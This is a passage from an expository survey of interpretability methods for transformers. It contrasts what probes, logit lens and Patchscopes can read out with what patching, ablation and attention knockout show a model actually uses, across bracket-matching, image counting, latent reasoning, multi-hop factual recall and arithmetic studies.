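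### Matching brackets

The best-controlled comparison of the two kinds of evidence uses a task in which every intermediate quantity is known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Depth is the number of open brackets, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting.

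The models had two blocks with one attention head each and a residual stream at most 64 numbers wide. The basic task had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, and harder variants went up to 40 types and a depth of 18. The models got at least 98 per cent of closing brackets right when these came at least ten positions after their partners.

Sharma and colleagues could read all three quantities, though not equally well. In the basic model, a linear probe's estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true values. For distance the correlation was only 0.35, and the estimates were less accurate than always guessing the average. A probe for the top of the stack was right every time. The attention pattern also showed the top of the stack, since the second block's head put about 98 per cent or more of its weight on the correct opening bracket, compared with between 1 and 2 per cent if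 attention had been spread evenly.

They then intervened on each quantity and measured the change in long-distance accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Intervention | Models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | Harder variants | 0 |
| Remove 2 distance directions | Basic | 0.000 |
| Remove 2 random directions | Basic | −0.197 |
| Block attention to the correct bracket | Harder variants | −0.967 |
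| Block attention to a random position | Harder variants | −0.014 |

Removing what the depth and distance probes had found made almost no difference, while blocking a single attention connection left the models almost unable to do the task. Removing random directions did more damage than removing the distance directions, so the model was sensitive to other changes at that site.

To find where the model retrieves the right bracket, Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to another type, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then restored the original activations, one point at a time, at the position where the model makes that prediction. This had essentially no effect at any point before the second block's attention, but completely recovered the correct answer after it.

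Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the complete recovery was guaranteed, because no later sublayer brings in information from other positions. The earlier failures, however, show that the position did not yet contain information about which type of bracket to close.

The claim that the model doesn't use depth and distance is weaker than the table suggests. Removing 16 distance directions cut accuracy by 0.316 and removing 32 cut it by 0.458, although results varied widely and removing random directions still cut it more. More importantly, removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys of the second block's head reduced its attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions that seemed useless therefore help determine where the head attends.

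The order of the computation may explain this. Sharma and colleagues trained the depth and distance probes on the final block's output, and their description suggests that they also removed the probe directions there. By that point the head has already attended to a bracket, and the model has little further use for depth. If they did remove the directions there, the experiment shows that depth isn't needed at the very end, but it may still have been needed earlier.

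They also removed the direction that the top-of-stack probe had found, which did much less damage than blocking attention. The model computes its prediction from the final block output, so that output must contain the type of bracket to close. Removing the direction must therefore have left a usable copy of this information.

Not every model learned the same mechanism. In one training run, the first block's head became the specialised one, and accuracy was similar. The mechanism also varied somewhat when Sharma and colleagues trained the architecture on simple template sentences in which distracting phrases separated a verb from the subject it had to agree with. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second block reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs, but in the fourth they had to block it in both blocks. They do not report removing probed directions for these sentences,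 so this experiment supports their result about attention more than their claim about unused information.

Both tasks depend on retrieving one token, which suits a single sharp attention connection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the information that can be read out and the information the model uses could be smaller in tasks that combine several intermediate results, such as chaining facts or doing mathematics. They also haven't tested larger models.

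### Counting objects in images

A probe can also fail at a place that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found examples of both mismatches in a vision transformer with 12 layers. Such a model divides an image into square patches and treats each as a token. It also has an extra token, called CLS, from which it produces its answer. They trained the model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did perfectly, and compared what probes could read with what activation patching could change:

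| Token and depth | Probe's accuracy on the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Low, but rising | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Above 90% | Yes |

For example, Huang and Chang used one image containing shapes A and B and another containing only A. They copied the middle-layer activation at A from the run on the first image into the run on the second, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. Since A was in both images, the activation at A must have carried something about the rest of the image. It didn't carry an exact count, because copying the activation at one shape from an image of three into a run that should give 1 raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

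Attention may plausibly explain the mismatches. In the middle layers, CLS is still collecting information from the object tokens, so patching CLS has little effect because later layers add more information to it. In the final layers, the object tokens contain the count, but CLS no longer seems to take it from them. Huang and Chang regard this account as preliminary. Their probes read one token at a time and could have missed a count spread over several tokens.

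These results come from one model and artificial images, with patching on 20 pairs, but they show why experimenters shouldn't choose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives a milder example from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe along one direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so it didn't single out layer 5, where intervening along that direction had its largest effect. In another model, BAGEL, a probe succeeded only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

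### Orderly vectors in latent reasoning models

Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps without writing them as text. Several times before it answers, such a model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input. Researchers call each of these vectors a latent thought.

Two such systems, Coconut and CODI, seemed to produce readable thoughts. When Coconut had to follow links through a graph, its thoughts appeared to keep several possible paths open and then narrow them down, as in breadth-first search. On school mathematics problems, CODI's thoughts could be decoded into intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

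*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested these interpretations on GPT-2 small versions of both systems. One control used Coconut's training schedule but replaced the vectors fed back into the model with fixed, learned tokens. It showed the same search-like pattern, and on mathematics its thought positions matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The patterns therefore can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search or a scratchpad. Another control kept the feedback but sometimes mixed up the stages of the training schedule, and its search pattern ran in the opposite direction.

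They also removed all the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Mathematics, with thoughts | Mathematics, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Feedback, mixed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

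On the graph problems, Coconut and CODI did as well without their thoughts as with them. This shows that they had another way to reach the answer, but the thoughts could still have affected the answer when they were present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the models on a different question and patched in the thoughts from the original one. This recovered none of the original behaviour on the graph problems. On mathematics, patching all the thoughts together had a strong effect in both systems, but patching individual thoughts had only a small one.

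Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. Even on the graph problems, they could change some models' answers by amplifying the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. In Coconut and in the control without feedback, this worked better than amplifying random directions. But the amplification had to be strong, and they acknowledge that interventions can push a model into states it wouldn't normally reach. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the thoughts can control the answer than that they normally do.

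The researchers trained small models separately for each task, so some of the difference between graphs and mathematics may come from training. Their warning also applies to better readout tools. They cite work by Bhatia and colleagues in which the Jacobian lens, the tool that revealed "spider", suggested a strategy, but interventions on the same directions didn't support it.

### Attention weights and their effects

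Researchers also read out attention weights, and these need the same test. In the bracket models, a large weight did mark an essential connection, but only the knockout established this.

*Attention Residuals* (2026) introduced an architecture that offers a further test. Instead of reading the plain sum in the residual stream, each sublayer calculates a weight a_i for the output h_i of each earlier stage and reads the weighted average:

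```
input = sum over i of a_i × h_i,   where the a_i sum to one
```

One can therefore see directly how much a layer takes from each earlier stage, and a single block's output no longer contains everything later layers can use. As a result, removing information from that output doesn't remove it from the model.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a model of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, in which the weights apply to groups of layers. The model had to look up a value in a short list, such as the word paired with "Alice", and choose among four options. For each source, Javadov set its weight to zero, scaled up the others and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer:

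| Source | Weight in attention sublayers | Fall when removed | Weight in MLP sublayers | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older groups of layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent completed group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In both kinds of sublayer, the source with the largest weight was not the one whose removal had the largest effect. The MLPs gave the embedding less than half the weight of the current group, but removing the embedding did about five times as much damage as removing the current group. A weight only multiplies a vector, and the effect of removing that vector depends on what it contains and whether the model can get the same information from another source. Removing the most recent completed group had almost no effect, and Javadov notes that other sources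 may have compensated.

Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. The formula gave the current group 84 per cent of the weight on average, whatever the prompt. Someone looking at a chart of these weights could have mistaken a default setting for a learned pattern.

This is indirect evidence about ordinary attention patterns, because the weights select layers rather than tokens. It also comes from one trained model that answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

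### When patching misleads

So far, interventions have served as the check on what researchers read out. But an intervention can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when experimenters patch only one direction of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, then

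```
patched = target + (source · v − target · v) × v
```

where "source" and "target" are the activations from the two runs.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

```
hidden = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3
```

The third unit carries the signal. The output does not depend on the first unit, and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. But patching along an equal mixture of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because the first unit differs between the runs, patching along the mixture moves the second unit away from zero. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the mixture represents x in the working network.

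The MLPs of a transformer leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 activations but writes to a residual stream 768 numbers wide, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked at indirect object identification, in which the model must give the name that appears only once. They used gradient descent to find directions representing whether that name comes first or second, a method called distributed alignment search. Then they patched them:

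| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall above 100 per cent means the model favoured the wrong name on average. Patching the direction in the MLP had a considerable effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the MLP has learned to represent the order of the names.

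Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes developers of distributed alignment search, argues that testing an explanation by removing the ineffective part can reject a correct one. In the toy network, the third unit's direction also has a part that can't affect the output. Removing this part makes the same patch produce 1.8 instead of 5, although everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal.

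They also object that the measure can show a fall of about 50 per cent when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. They regard changing 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the preference halfway can matter even if it never changes an answer by itself.

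Wu and colleagues are right that the test of removing the ineffective part isn't decisive. But the experiment with random weights and the comparison with patching the whole MLP don't depend on that test. The two groups also agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream gave the intended answer in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the MLP.

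Makelov and colleagues recommend applying such searches to the residual stream, which everything written to a position has to pass through, and checking the result in other ways. The spider-to-ant swap changed block outputs, so it is less exposed to this problem than a direction found inside an MLP. The evidence from the swap is also stronger because the lens had already found "spider" in runs without any intervention.

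### Which evidence supports which claim

The claim that a researcher can make depends on how the readout and the intervention fit together:

| Evidence | What one can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds on new cases and clearly beats a control task | The information, or something closely related, is present at that site | Whether the model uses it |
| Removing the probe's direction changes nothing | The model can do without that direction at that site | Whether it uses another copy, or used the information earlier |
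| Patching a site changes the answer, but probes fail there | The site can affect the answer | What it represents |
| Blocking one attention connection ruins the answer, and blocking others doesn't | The model needs that connection | What information travels along it |
| A result is readable in ordinary runs, and swapping it gives the answer implied by the new value | The model can use that result as an intermediate step | How it computed the result, and whether it also has a shortcut |

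The last combination comes closest to identifying a reasoning step, provided that the swap works on prompts that weren't used to find the direction and that random changes of the same size don't have the same effect. If replacing Texas with California in the Dallas prompt changed "Austin" to a word other than "Sacramento", that would show only that the site affects the answer. To claim that the model moves "Texas" from one position to another through a particular head, a researcher would also have to block that connection and show that the swap stops working.

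## Chaining facts within a single forward pass

Two-step factual questions are a good test of what measuring each part of the model adds, because the intermediate result is a single name. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the answer is Yoko Ono and the bridge entity is John Lennon, whom the prompt never mentions. If the model uses Lennon as an intermediate step, his name should be readable somewhere in its activations, some component should carry it to the end of the prompt, and later layers should look up his spouse. Researchers first looked for the name in block outputs, then used attention knockout and component studies to find out how the model gets from the first fact to the second.

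### Early evidence for a bridge entity

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its 45,595 prompts covered 52 types of question, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the block output at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then swapped in a song by another singer, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the score fell. At the best layer, it fell in 71 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 78 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

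For the second step, they changed the same block output x slightly, in the direction that raises the score of the bridge entity fastest:

```
x̂ = x + α × ∇ score(x)
```

The second step counted as present if a tiny increase in α made the model's output more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of cases for the three models, so the rate did not rise with model size. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 question types passed both tests in more than 64 per cent of cases.

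All of this evidence comes from block outputs, and it is fairly weak. The 71 per cent comes from the last block, where the score is the probability that the model would write "Stevie" as its next word. No later block uses that output, so it can't help the model answer the question. The second test records only the direction of a change, so a question can pass even if the effect is too small to alter the answer.

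### Bridge entity first, answer later

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed an order for the steps. They studied six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes to read entities from block outputs. This method copies an output vector into the placeholder "x" at the end of a second prompt, after a list of names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"). If the model then writes about John Lennon, for example, the vector counts as encoding him. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes doesn't rely on every layer using the final layer's format. However, the model keeps processing the vector after the copy, so part of identifying the entity may happen in the second prompt.

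On questions that the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, and the answer at the last token of the prompt in 71 to 86 per cent. The average layer at which each stage first showed up was as follows:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the subject | Information passes to the last token | Answer at the last token |
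|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

The evidence for the first and last stages comes from block outputs alone. For the middle stage, Biran and colleagues used attention knockout, blocking the last token from attending to the subject in seven layers at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They also tested whether they could read the bridge entity at the last token or in what a sublayer added there. At least one of these tests was positive for 78 to 97 per cent of correct answers, but this combined figure doesn't show how often the knockout alone had an effect.

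They then looked separately at what the attention and MLP sublayers add at the last token. In Llama 2 13B, the final prediction was the top word for at least one MLP sublayer in 68.5 per cent of correct cases, and for at least one attention sublayer in 28.8 per cent. This suggests that MLP sublayers contribute more to producing the answer than attention sublayers, which the block update alone would not show.

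One of their results fits the staged account badly. In three of the six models, the intermediate answer (such as John Lennon) became readable at the last token later, on average, than the final answer (such as Yoko Ono). In Llama 2 13B, the averages were layers 18.2 and 16.9. If the model moved the intermediate answer to the last token and then used it there to find the final answer, the intermediate answer should become readable first. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so this is only a hint, but later work found the same problem on a larger scale.

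### Running a vector through the same layers twice

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong although it answered both single-fact questions correctly. They suspected that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could look up the second fact. To test this they introduced back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the block output of one token at some layer, such as layer 20.
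2. Run the same question again, and replace that token's block output at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and read the answer.
4. Try other pairs of layers, and count the question as fixed if any pair gives the right answer.

In this example, the saved vector passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. Back-patching at the subject fixed 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and back-patching at the last token fixed 36 to 62 per cent.

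These rates are the best of many attempts. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and nobody knows in advance which pair will work for a given question. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is therefore not a practical way to answer questions. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the subject worked best when the saved vector came from a low layer, where the first step takes place. Patches at the last token worked best when the vector came from a high layer and went into a low one. One would expect this pattern if each step sometimes needs more layers than the model has left.

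There is weaker evidence that the failures occur because the bridge entity appears too late. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones in four of the six models, by 3 layers in Llama 3 8B but only 0.2 in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching also uses only block outputs, so it can show that another pass through the lower layers helps, but not which heads or MLPs supply the missing fact.

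### Tracing support for the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses Biran and colleagues' dataset to trace how support for an output word passes between layers and positions. It distinguishes four stages for a single fact such as "Imagine's performer is": the model adds information at the entity, extracts an attribute from it, adds information at the relation word, and extracts an attribute from that. When the model failed two-step questions, the error often arose in the last stage, where support for conflicting words disrupted the right prediction.

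This explanation of the failures differs from "too late", since the needed information may be available but outweighed by support for a competing word. A block output at the last token could show that two words are competing, but not which layers and positions the support for each came from. The remedy Yu and colleagues propose is still similar to back-patching. Their method, back attention, makes information from higher layers available to lower ones.

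In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components involved in two-step reasoning in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 720 attention heads. They used integrated gradients to compute attribution circuits for 100 two-step questions, comparing each prompt with one about a different subject. MLPs dominated in layers 0 to 10, and another group stood out in layers 17 to 22. Both heads and MLPs mattered in layers 29 to 35.

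They then ran the prompts about the different subject again, patching in one head's original output at a time, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned for the bridge entity and for the final answer. Of the 54 heads that recovered at least 1 per cent of either preference, 14 mainly affected the bridge entity, 9 mainly affected the answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge-entity heads and 31 for the answer heads, a gap that random relabelling would rarely produce (p = 0.016).

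This experiment doesn't clearly support the staged account, because it doesn't show that the 14 heads produce "Lennon" while the model answers the two-step question. The researchers measured the heads' effect on the bridge entity using only the first-step question ("The performer of Imagine is"), whose answer is the bridge entity. Some of the heads may just help the model output a name, which would also explain why they are in much higher layers than those where Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity.

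Zhao and colleagues' results on changing facts are a better argument for looking at components. They gave the model a new fact by training only selected parts of it, then asked questions that require combining the new fact with others. These are their results on 1,000 cases:

| Parts trained | Correct on the new fact | Correct on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
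| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges | 26.4% | 15.1% |

When the researchers trained only the MLPs, the model could often recall the new fact but not reason with it. Therefore, storing a fact and making it available to later steps seem to involve partly different components. This is evidence about which components control the behavior, but it doesn't fully explain how the model chains facts.

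### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

The staged account predicts that a bridge entity becomes readable before any result that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four steps. One such question would ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born, which runs through Lennon, Ono and Japan to Tokyo. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions that the model being tested answered correctly both as a whole and one fact at a time.

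They applied Patchscopes to block outputs and compared the earliest layer at which the first bridge entity was readable at the subject with the earliest layer at which the answer was readable at the last token. For Llama 3 8B, the answer often came first:

| Steps | Questions where both were readable | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

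Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion in two-step questions, but this is true only of the averages (layer 4.6 for the bridge entity and 10.1 for the answer). On four-step questions, the averages were inverted in one of the two models (5.6 for the first bridge entity and 4.2 for the answer). In the other model, GPT-J, they were in the order that the staged account predicts (5.4 and 9.5).

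The measure is also sensitive to noise, because it takes the earliest success among many attempts and Patchscopes can produce random text from low layers, including common names such as those of countries and cities. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90 per cent of outputs least similar to the question. The four-step averages in Llama 3 8B were almost equal, at 5.9 and 5.8, when they filtered across the whole dataset, but were 5.9 and 5.1 when they filtered each question separately.

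An early answer could also be a guess. "The capital of the country" may make "Tokyo" somewhat likely before the model has identified the country. Liu and colleagues' own explanation is close to this. They propose that MLPs in low layers recall many loosely related facts at several tokens at once, and that attention in higher layers then extracts the relevant ones. They describe the answer as a sum over possible routes:

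```
P(answer | question) = sum over routes of
    P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question)
```

On one route, the model works through every bridge entity, and on another it recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question. In this account, the staged order is just the most likely route.

To test this, they added noise to the subject's embedding and copied activations from that run into a normal run, one token and layer at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing low layers in this way at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did, and more so on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Disturbing attention at the last token in high layers also had a clear effect, which grew with the number of steps.

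The researchers could find the inversion from block outputs alone, but they had to intervene on the attention and MLP outputs separately to support their account of recall and extraction. Even so, a sensitive activation near the end of the prompt could carry an early guess at the answer, or only the information that the question asks for a capital.

### A second fact that the upper layers can't look up

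Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, so they knew exactly which combinations of facts each model had seen. The 8-layer models learned 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Their training also included two-step questions, but these used only 95 per cent of the facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only as single facts.

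The researchers then tested new two-step questions. They also trained a looped version, whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four:

| First fact practised in two-step questions? | Second fact practised? | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | About 0% | 97% |
| No | No | About 0% | 84% |

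An appendix gives about 60 per cent for the last looped result. The ordinary model had learned every fact, but it couldn't use a fact as the second step unless its training had included examples of that use.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers learn to look up facts. When the model learns "Lennon's spouse is Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers can find "Ono", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the model doesn't identify "Lennon" until layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up his spouse, which they didn't learn to do from training on the single fact.

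Two tests support this explanation. First, the researchers fitted a linear map from the block output at layer 5 to the final one. The map was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-step questions, so the upper layers do more than pass on a result when a question has two steps. Block outputs were enough to show this difference. Second, the researchers blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity had only a minor effect. For two-step questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first, where the model stores the bridge entity, reduced accuracy to almost zero. This shows that the extra work in the upper layers depends on reading the bridge entity's position.

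The looped model uses the same weights in both halves, so anything that the lower layers can look up is also available to the upper ones. This is similar to back-patching, but if someone back-patched the ordinary small model, its lower layers probably wouldn't recognise the bridge entity. In that model, the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input word, compared with 0.81 in the looped model. The success of back-patching in Llama and Pythia suggests that large pretrained models use more compatible formats at different depths, but confirming this would require the same comparison in those models.

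### When the facts are in the prompt

Attention patterns are most revealing in symbolic tasks where the model can read every fact from the prompt. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) studies a small transformer trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal, given a prompt that lists all the tree's connections. The attention patterns showed backward chaining, in which the model starts at the goal and climbs one level of the tree per layer. For a tree with the connections A→B, B→C and C→D and the goal D, one layer finds C, the next finds B, and the next finds A.

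One could perhaps read C, B and A from the block outputs at successive layers. The attention patterns also show which connection the model used to get from each node to the one above it, so this explanation is much more complete than any the same method has produced for chained facts.

Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, trained probes to recover the reasoning tree from a model's attention patterns. The tree shows which statements in the prompt the answer depends on and at which step each is used. The probes worked on a GPT-2 model trained to find the k-th smallest number in a list and, to some extent, on the pretrained model LLaMA with simple problems in ordinary language. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model follows the tree to reach its answer.

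How far such results apply to large models depends mainly on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights. In a tree task, every intermediate result is a token that a head can attend to. The prompt about "Imagine" contains no token for John Lennon, so an attention pattern can show that the last token reads from "Imagine" but not that the model has retrieved the song's performer at that position. Explaining that step requires looking at weights or MLP activations. Large models may also use several routes at once, whereas a small model trained on a single task is less likely to learn more than one. Biran and colleagues studied one prominent route and think that others most likely exist.

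### A correct answer without a bridge entity

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, showed that a model can even answer new two-step questions without taking two steps. When they trained models on invented single facts and no two-step questions, the models failed on two-step questions, as expected. They attribute this failure to the training data, which never requires a model to treat an entity it has output, such as "Lennon", as the same entity when it appears in the input.

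They tested this in GPT-2 by replacing "Lennon" in "Lennon, spouse" with the vector that the model forms after "Imagine, performer". The model completely failed to produce the right answer. They then added training examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself ("Lennon → Lennon"), which they call an identity bridge. Models trained with these examples answered nearly all of the new two-step questions when there was only one kind of first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations increased to nine.

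This looks like learning to reason in two steps, but a much simpler model did the same. It has one layer and no selective attention, and it just adds up the scores that each input token gives to each possible output. An example with invented scores shows how this can work:

| Input token | John Lennon | Another performer | Yoko Ono | Another spouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
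| performer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| spouse | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 0 | −2 | 5 | 4 |

"Imagine" and "performer" together favour Lennon, the right answer to the first step. Adding "spouse" rules out the performers and favours all spouses equally, so the model picks "Yoko Ono" because "Imagine" gives that name a small score directly, without looking up Lennon's spouse. Without the identity bridge, that score would be 0 and the two spouses would tie.

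Lin and colleagues prove for this simple model that, with one kind of first relation and enough entities, the identity bridge ensures that the right answer outscores all others on every new two-step question. Without the bridge, the right answer never outscores all others. The direct score arises because gradient descent favours weights with shared structure. The model learns to link Lennon to both "Lennon" and "Ono". Because it has also learned to link "Imagine" to Lennon, "Imagine" picks up part of the link to "Ono".

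When the researchers added more relations, GPT-2's accuracy fell much as the simple model's had, and its output scores had a similar structure. They conclude that GPT-2 also tends to use a shortcut here, though similar behaviour doesn't prove that it uses the same mechanism. When they used smaller initial weights or penalised large weights more strongly, accuracy on the harder tasks largely recovered. The block outputs after "Imagine, performer" also moved closer to those for "Lennon", which is more like a real intermediate step. Comparing block outputs can therefore help to distinguish the shortcut from a solution with a real intermediate step, but the researchers learned how the shortcut works from the scores of individual input tokens.

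### How to detect a shortcut

The usual test is to remove part of the question. Biran and colleagues discarded a question if the model still answered correctly when given only "The spouse of the performer is", which would suggest it was guessing a famous name, or only "The spouse of Imagine is", which would suggest a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono. This filter removed about 10 to 14 per cent of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

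Lin and colleagues used a similar test on pretrained models they had fine-tuned on single facts. They asked, for example, in which city a novel was born, leaving out the word "author". The probability of the author's birthplace rose when the model had learned to answer the full two-step question, but rose only slightly when it still got that question wrong. They interpret this as evidence of a direct link between the subject and the answer. But a novel has no birthplace, so the model might fill in the missing author and then take both steps. For the same reason, Biran and colleagues' filter may discard some genuine two-step reasoning.

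The filter can also miss shortcuts. A model that has memorised the whole combination of "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" may fail when any part is missing, and so pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in their small model early in training. The logit lens showed the answer becoming probable before the bridge entity had clearly formed. Later in training, the bridge entity appeared first and the model began to answer new questions.

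Another warning sign of a shortcut, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a model answers the two-step question correctly but gets one of the single facts wrong. Getting both facts right doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the model can still recall the final answer from memory without combining them.

The best test for an individual question is the kind of swap Gurnee and colleagues made with spiders and ants. If replacing Lennon with Stevie Wonder at the subject changes the answer to Wonder's spouse, the model can use the bridge entity. To check whether it also has a shortcut, one could remove the bridge entity without replacing it and measure how much of the preference for "Yoko Ono" remains, though self-repair could inflate the result.

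## Arithmetic and mathematical problems

When a model answers 95 to the prompt "36+59=", its block outputs contain that number some layers before the last. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the block outputs of Llama 3 8B at every layer and position. They could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

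Probing shows where the answer appears, but not how the model got it. To reach a sum of 95, a model could recall the answer from memory, add column by column and carry the 1, or combine several rough guesses. A probe might find 95 in the same place in all three cases. Researchers have therefore looked inside the transformer blocks. They agree fairly well on which components take part, but less on what those components compute.

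### Attention brings the numbers, MLPs produce the result

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, described a division of labour that later studies have mostly kept. They asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 36 plus 59?" and patched in the output of one attention or MLP sublayer from a question with other numbers. If r is the answer to the question the activation came from and r′ is the answer to the question the model is processing, they computed

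```
effect = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]
```

where P is a probability before the patch and P* is the same probability after it. The effect was large at three kinds of site: the first MLP at the tokens of the two numbers, attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs at the last token around layer 20.

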